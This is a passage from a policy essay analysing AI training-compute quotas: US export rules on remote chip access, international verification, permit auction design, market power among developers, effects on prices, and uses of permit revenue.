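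The rule still applies after chips are sold. If a foreign data centre later rents its chips to a Chinese company above the limit, its owner or operator needs a licence, even one that took no part in the original purchase. Suppliers must ask data centres about their customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign to resolve before the sale, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Restricted companies can't avoid the rule by having others do the training. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that a licence is also needed when a data centre's computing goes into models that others train for these companies or supply to them.

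The bureau also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls on the chips they can buy.

In an analysis of the rule, ChinaTalk estimates that rented computing abroad makes up about a fifth of China's supply, and about a third of what it could use to train the most advanced models, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. About 94% of the overseas computing that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is in three data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor, which makes enforcement easier. In ChinaTalk's model, each tenth of the rented computing that the rule stops puts China's frontier compute a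 little more than a month further behind schedule by the end of 2028, and stopping half would put it five or six months behind. ChinaTalk stresses that these are delays in compute, and that the effect on the capability of Chinese models would probably be smaller.

It is uncertain whether the rule stops half. The company that runs the two largest data centres in Johor gets 69% of its revenue from a single customer, probably ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. If officials accept that much of this work is for recommender systems, the exemption could remove a large part of the rule's effect. Chips also reach Chinese companies through intermediaries. The rule doesn't currently cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent from one in Virginia, though the analysts expect the bureau to clarify this.

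The legal basis is disputed too. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau previously told companies that export rules didn't apply to providing computing capacity as a service. The bureau also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. It now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited much of this renting.

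The rule is the closest working model for enforcing a training quota across borders. The United States could use the same power to require data centres with American chips to see a permit before supplying a large training run, even in countries with no quota of their own. But this power comes from control of the chip supply, and a country that doesn't control an important part of it could offer little except access to its market in exchange for compliance. American control is also incomplete, because ChinaTalk estimates that about four fifths of China's compute isn't rented abroad, and a ban on sales gives China more reason to make its own chips.

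### One country's quota or a shared cap

A single legislature can pass a national quota, and the country's courts, tax authorities and inspectors can enforce it. The country can act on its own companies within a year or two, and repeal the quota if it fails. The risk is that other countries catch up while the quota is in force. This gives the authority a reason to keep the cap loose, so a national quota is likely to be weakest when foreign competitors are closest.

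A cap that several countries shared would ease this pressure. If the United States and China both reduced training by half, their relative positions would stay the same, so each could accept a stricter limit than it would impose alone. They would need to agree on how to divide the permits, and would face the same dispute over per-capita and historical shares as Plan A. If permits could be traded, governments would also have to decide whether an American company could buy Chinese ones. Such sales might be efficient, but they would shift the balance that had made the agreement acceptable, so governments would probably forbid or limit them.

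Enforcement between governments is much harder. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) starts from the premise that an agreement may be politically possible only if each state can tell whether the others are complying. No court can fine China or the United States $10 billion, so the main sanction would be that the other side stopped complying too. Violations would have to be detected early enough for that threat to matter.

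The 6% error that Larsen and Dean hope to achieve inside companies would probably be too large here. ChinaTalk's figures imply that China has the equivalent of about 6 million H100s, so a 6% error would leave 360,000 unaccounted for. At 40% of their rated speed, these could perform 10^27 FLOP in about 80 days. Inspectors would therefore need to account for nearly all the large clusters, and an agreement would have to rely more on chip counts and data-centre controls than on companies' own records of their activity.

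Some of the technology for this doesn't exist in a reliable form. Fist and colleagues want the government to speed up work on ways for parties that distrust each other to verify an agreement. They also want it to extend the American lead over China, so that the United States has more time to manage risks and a stronger position in negotiations. A strict national quota would use up part of that lead before negotiations began, though it would also give the United States something to offer.

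Lifland and colleagues would start with domestic limits and move to international ones as early as possible. The domestic stage would produce much of what an international agreement needs, including a register of chips, trained inspectors and an agreed way to count operations. It would also give China some evidence that the United States was willing to restrain its own companies. Chinese inspectors would still need to see enough inside American data centres to believe the figures, and companies that guard their methods from one another would resist letting them in.

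## Who would gain: competition, prices and revenue

An enforceable quota is valuable to a developer because the developer can train a model with it and because competitors can't use the same permits. Critics fear that the largest developers would buy permits they hardly need to keep them from competitors. Bornstein and Bedi already call the market for frontier models an oligopoly, because a newcomer needs tens of billions of dollars for chips before it can compete.

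### Paying to keep a rival out

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery explained in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982) why an incumbent may outbid a newcomer. Suppose the incumbent is the only supplier and earns 100. If a newcomer gets the only permit on sale, the two compete, prices fall, and each earns 30. The newcomer will therefore pay up to 30 for the permit, while the incumbent will pay up to 70, the amount it would lose to competition. The incumbent wins at a price just above 30 and is better off than if it had lost, even if it never uses the permit. *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* notes that the argument extends to a monopolist that is less efficient at research than its rivals.

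Economists have questioned whether this describes patents. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out that the model is deterministic, so even a tiny lead shuts a rival out. In real research nobody knows who will succeed first, and a company with a profitable product has less reason to hurry an invention that would replace it. This objection is weaker for a permit auction, because the winning bidder is certain to get the permit. If the newcomer's training run has only a 50% chance of success, the permit is worth 15 to the newcomer and 35 to the incumbent, so the incumbent still wins the auction.

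In frontier AI, several companies already sell leading models, which is a more important difference from the example. Suppose five companies earn 20 each, and a sixth would reduce that to 15 each. The newcomer would pay up to 15 for a permit, but its entry would cost each incumbent only 5. Together the incumbents would lose 25, so they could afford to outbid it, but each would prefer that another company paid, so they would probably have to collude to keep it out.

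The number of permits matters too. In the original example, if any one of three permits would let a newcomer in, the incumbent would have to buy all three for 90 to protect 70. With two permits, it would pay 60 and still gain. A company is therefore most likely to buy permits to keep competitors out if it is far ahead and the authority sells only a few large permits.

### Bidders who care who else wins

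When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine inherited 176 intercontinental missiles. The United States and Russia had no use for them but feared that they would spread to other countries, and both paid Ukraine to give them up. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, developed a model of such sales. A seller has one indivisible object. If buyer i wins at price p, the results are:

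winner's gain = π_i − p

loss to each other buyer j = α_ij

Here π_i is what the object is worth to buyer i, and α_ij is the harm that buyer j suffers when i wins.

Suppose a permit for one very large run is worth $1 billion to developer E and nothing to rival developers F and G, which lack the chips to use it. If E wins, F loses $800 million in profits and G loses $700 million. E wins an ordinary auction, because neither rival alone will pay $1 billion. But F and G together would pay up to $1.5 billion to keep the permit unsold, so a seller that could collect from both would earn more by not selling it.

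Suppose F could make $300 million by using the permit. It would bid up to $1.1 billion, including $800 million to stop E, and would outbid the developer that could make the most money from the permit. G could leave the bidding to F. In *Strategic nonparticipation*, Jehiel and Moldovanu (1996) found that some bidders do best by staying out, although staying out doesn't protect them from the harm.

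Developers care who else trains a leading model because they could lose customers to it. Their bids would then partly reflect fear of a competitor, which weakens the argument that an auction moves permits to their best use. Jehiel and Moldovanu (2005), in *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms*, trace many of the unusual results in such auctions to bidders' valuations depending on the outcome.

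The 1996 model fits a training quota less well in other respects. An authority can divide permits, and it shouldn't try to maximize revenue. To collect the $1.5 billion, the seller would have to threaten to sell to E if F and G refused to pay, and a government could hardly make that threat about a dangerous training run. Jehiel and colleagues mention that a sale could also harm the seller, but set this case aside. An AI authority would cap training to limit harm to the public, so it should set the number of permits based on that harm before bidding starts.

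### A large developer in the resale market

Even after a fair first allocation, a large developer could influence the price at which companies resell permits. *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (Hahn, 1982) analysed a market in which a single firm can do this. In the model, as Montero (2009) describes it in *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets*, one large firm trades with many small ones that accept the market price, and all of them receive their permits free. The large firm has a reason to distort the market unless it starts with exactly the number of permits it would use under perfect competition.

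Suppose 30 permits are available to a large developer and a group of small developers. To each side, another permit is worth $300 million, minus $10 million for each permit that side already holds. Under perfect competition, each side would use 15 permits and the price would be $150 million.

| Permits the large developer receives | Permits it uses | Resale price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | $100 million |
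| 15 | 15 | $150 million |
| 30 | 20 | $200 million |

A developer that starts with all 30 permits sells only 10, because selling more would lower the price of every permit it sells. If it starts with none, it buys only 10 to keep the price down. In both cases the permits produce $250 million less value than they could.

The model requires many small buyers, but few small companies can afford a frontier run. Montero tried extending it to two large firms and a tiny group of small ones. The extended model predicted almost no trade between the large firms, and total costs twice as high as if they had bargained, a result he considers unreasonable. An authority therefore couldn't rely on theory to predict how five developers would trade.

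Developers also compete for customers, so a large one might keep permits to raise its rivals' costs. This might not be visible in trading records. In a numerical example of Montero's, a firm with market power over both permits and products raised the prices of both, but the number of permits traded didn't change.

### Sulphur permits and taxi medallions

Legislatures rarely use tradable rights outside environmental and natural-resource law. *Regulatory Trading* (Weisbach, 2023) lists taxi licences, airport landing slots and liquor licences among the few exceptions.

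In the American market for sulphur permits, four companies received 43% of the permits for 1995 to 1999. Montero describes two studies that found no sign of market power. Emissions followed roughly the path expected under perfect competition. The four companies later bought many permits but also sold many, and a buyer trying to keep the price down would have had no reason to sell. But neither study directly compared permit prices with the cost of cutting pollution. Many power companies also had regional monopolies at the time, so they had less to gain from excluding one another than AI developers would.

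California's market for nitrogen oxide permits is a more worrying precedent. Nearly a quarter of the permits went to power stations that sold into an electricity market with known competition problems. According to research cited by Montero, generators used unusually high permit prices in 2000 and 2001 to justify higher bids for electricity. Another study found that some facilities held more permits than would be expected in a competitive market, but didn't establish why.

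New York's taxi medallions show what can happen when a quota lasts for decades. The city restricted the number of medallions in 1937, and there have been fewer than 14,000 ever since. By 2014 a medallion cost more than $1 million. Then drivers for Uber and similar services, who didn't need medallions, took many of the customers, and within about four years the price fell below $200,000.

The city had reserved about two fifths of the medallions for individual owners, which prevented large fleets from buying them all. But many owners had borrowed heavily to buy a medallion, and the crash in prices ruined them. Long-lived training permits could lose their value in the same way if developers learned to build equally good models below the threshold. Until then, permit holders would have a strong reason to oppose any increase in the cap.

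### What it would cost to protect newcomers

The simplest remedy is to limit the share of permits each holder can have. In the earlier auction of 30 permits, developers A and B won, and the permits produced $5.9 billion in value. If nobody could hold more than ten, A would drop out because it has no use for fewer than 20, and B, C and D would win. The total value would fall by only $100 million, and three developers would train instead of two.

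The government would lose much more. Together, B, C and D want exactly the number of permits on sale, so under Vickrey's rule they would pay nothing, compared with the $5.1 billion that A and B would have paid. A reserve price of $100 million per permit would recover $3 billion. The limit would also have to count permits held by subsidiaries and close partners, since large cloud companies own stakes in some developers.

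The authority could instead reserve ten permits for newcomers. Suppose the only newcomer values them at $800 million. B and C would win the other 20, and the total value would be $5.1 billion, $800 million less than without the reservation. The newcomer could win cheaply and resell to an incumbent, so the authority would have to restrict resale. The permits might then lie idle if the newcomer failed. Incumbents might also back newcomers that exist mainly to bid on their behalf. In 2015 American regulators denied $3.3 billion in small-business discounts to two spectrum bidders because Dish Network, a satellite television company, effectively controlled them.

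A newcomer would also need protection from retaliation. In an American spectrum auction in 1996 and 1997, U.S. West and a smaller company, McLeod, were competing for lot 378, a licence in Rochester, Minnesota. Klemperer (2002) describes how U.S. West placed bids ending in 378 on two Iowa licences that McLeod had been winning. McLeod stopped competing for Rochester. Such threats would be harder to make if bids were secret.

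Permits that expire would prevent a company from building up a large stock. In Montero's example, a firm that holds the entire initial stock of storable permits raises the opening price by 55% and total costs by 28%. But expiry also gives developers a reason to train just to avoid wasting a permit, which a training authority shouldn't encourage. Airlines face a similar incentive because they can lose airport slots that they don't use enough. Lufthansa said it would operate 18,000 unnecessary flights in the winter of 2021–22 to keep its slots.

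The government could buy back unused permits at the end of the year and cancel them. If a permit cost $150 million and the refund were $120 million, a developer would have little reason to do a low-value training run. But a developer could then buy a permit just to keep it from a rival for a year, at a net cost of only $30 million. The legislature would therefore have to decide whether it cares more about reducing training or protecting competition.

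Finally, the government could keep some permits for public research. Keeping five would forgo $750 million in revenue at the illustrative price, and the computing would cost about another $350 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. Universities could make little use of the permits without money for chips. They would also need staff who can manage large training runs, and Bornstein and Bedi report that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2023.

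Permits don't provide know-how either. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would make all AI research public so that dozens of companies could catch up with the leaders. This would help newcomers more than a few reserved permits would, but established developers would lose trade secrets they have paid for. It would also be dangerous if companies or governments could use the research to break the limits.

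### Would customers pay more?

A quota would make existing models more valuable. A developer that finished a strong model before the law took effect could go on selling it without a permit, while the cap delayed its competitors. If the model earned $5 billion a year and a new competitor would have halved that, each year's delay would be worth $2.5 billion to the developer. A permit auction would collect none of this gain. Leading developers' support for a quota is therefore weak evidence that it would serve the public.

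A quota could also push prices down, because developers could use the chips freed from training to serve customers. Suppose developers use 20% of their compute for training above the threshold and 40% to serve customers. If a quota halved the training share and all the freed chips went to serving customers, serving capacity would grow by a quarter. If customers' total spending on it stayed the same, the price per unit would fall by a fifth.

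Customers might not receive the whole saving. Suppose a developer charges $10 for a million tokens and spends $6 of that on computing. If computing costs fell by a fifth, the developer would save $1.20. But if competition also weakened, the developer could keep the price at $10 and raise its margin from $4 to $5.20.

The compute shortage of early 2026 suggests that customers would have used the extra capacity. In April, Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out* reported that renting one of Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell chips cost $4.08 an hour, up 48% in two months. Anthropic limited use at peak hours, and its service for software developers had been down for the equivalent of about 23 hours in 90 days. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, raised prices by more than 20% and began asking smaller customers for three-year contracts instead of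 one-year ones.

OpenAI closed its Sora video app partly to free computing for coding and business products. Developers can therefore move capacity between uses, but this capacity moved between products, not from training to customers. The shortage also doesn't show how much a quota would lower prices, because rental prices in a shortage reflect the last few available chips, and developers might use freed chips for experiments instead of serving customers. Over several years, chipmakers might expand more slowly if developers ordered fewer chips for training. A quota could also delay more efficient models, which make a given ability cheaper, so customers might pay less for today's models but wait longer for better ones.

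### Who would get the money

If the authority sold 30 permits a year at $150 million each, it would collect $4.5 billion a year. If it gave them away, developers would keep that value. Customers would probably pay no less, because developers could sell a free permit instead of using it.

Christoph proposes spending some of the revenue on auditing in poorer countries and suggests that groups of countries recognise each other's audits. Five percent of $4.5 billion would be $225 million a year, enough to set up serious inspection offices in several countries. But a national legislature would control the money and could stop the payments whenever it wanted to spend more at home.

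Plan A's Citizen's Dividend would be a much larger programme. Revenue from the training auction would come to about $13 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. The robot permits in the AI 2040 scenario would be worth up to $16 trillion, or about $47,000 each. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a footnote containing a forecast that the average person's real wealth will grow about 200-fold during the 2030s, partly because of the dividend. That forecast depends on an economy transformed by robots, which a training quota wouldn't create.

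Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, analyse Plan A's permits as a tax on capital combined with a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. In their model, once AI can do all essential work, almost all income goes to the owners of physical capital such as chips and robots. With a capital tax rate τ, and the proceeds paid out equally, income inequality, measured by its variance, is proportional to:

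(1 − τ)²

A 50% tax would therefore reduce the variance to a quarter of its untaxed level. The same few people would still own the capital, but everyone would share in its earnings. Growiec and colleagues think permits would be harder to evade than an ordinary tax, because companies would have to buy them before building anything.

This comparison leaves out that a capital tax also covers machines companies already own, whereas a permit for new machines makes the old ones more valuable. Permits for training runs are even less like a general capital tax, because they cover only one use of compute. The model assumes full automation and gives no estimate of revenue, so it can't show that a training quota would noticeably reduce inequality.

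Growiec and colleagues favour universal basic capital, under which everyone would own a share of capital. It would reduce inequality of wealth as well as income. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* adds that shared ownership, whether through individual holdings or a public investment fund, gives citizens more control over capital than a basic income does.

### A treasury that wants a larger cap

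A state that relies on permit revenue would want the cap that raises the most money. If the two groups of developers in the resale example bid competitively, an auction would raise $4 billion from 20 permits, $4.5 billion from 30 and $4 billion from 40. If 20 were the safe limit, the treasury would still gain $500 million by raising the cap to 30. It would resist going to 40, because the lower price would bring revenue back down to $4 billion. But if developers wanted twice as many permits at every price, revenue would peak at 60 permits, so the pressure to loosen the cap would grow as AI became more valuable.

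A dividend could give voters the same interest. Few people would notice a change in a dividend of $13 a person, but those who depended on tens of thousands of dollars a year might vote against any cut in permits that reduced their payments. Growiec and colleagues expect the owners of capital to lobby as well, to keep a basic income from growing as fast as the earnings of capital.

The legislature could give the job of setting the cap to a body that receives none of the money. It could also pay the revenue into a fund that spreads the dividend over many years, so that a tight cap in one year wouldn't immediately reduce anyone's income. But a later legislature could still change the rules if it needed money. In 2023 the EU began raising €20 billion for its plan to stop using Russian fossil fuels, partly by selling carbon permits it had intended to auction later in the decade.
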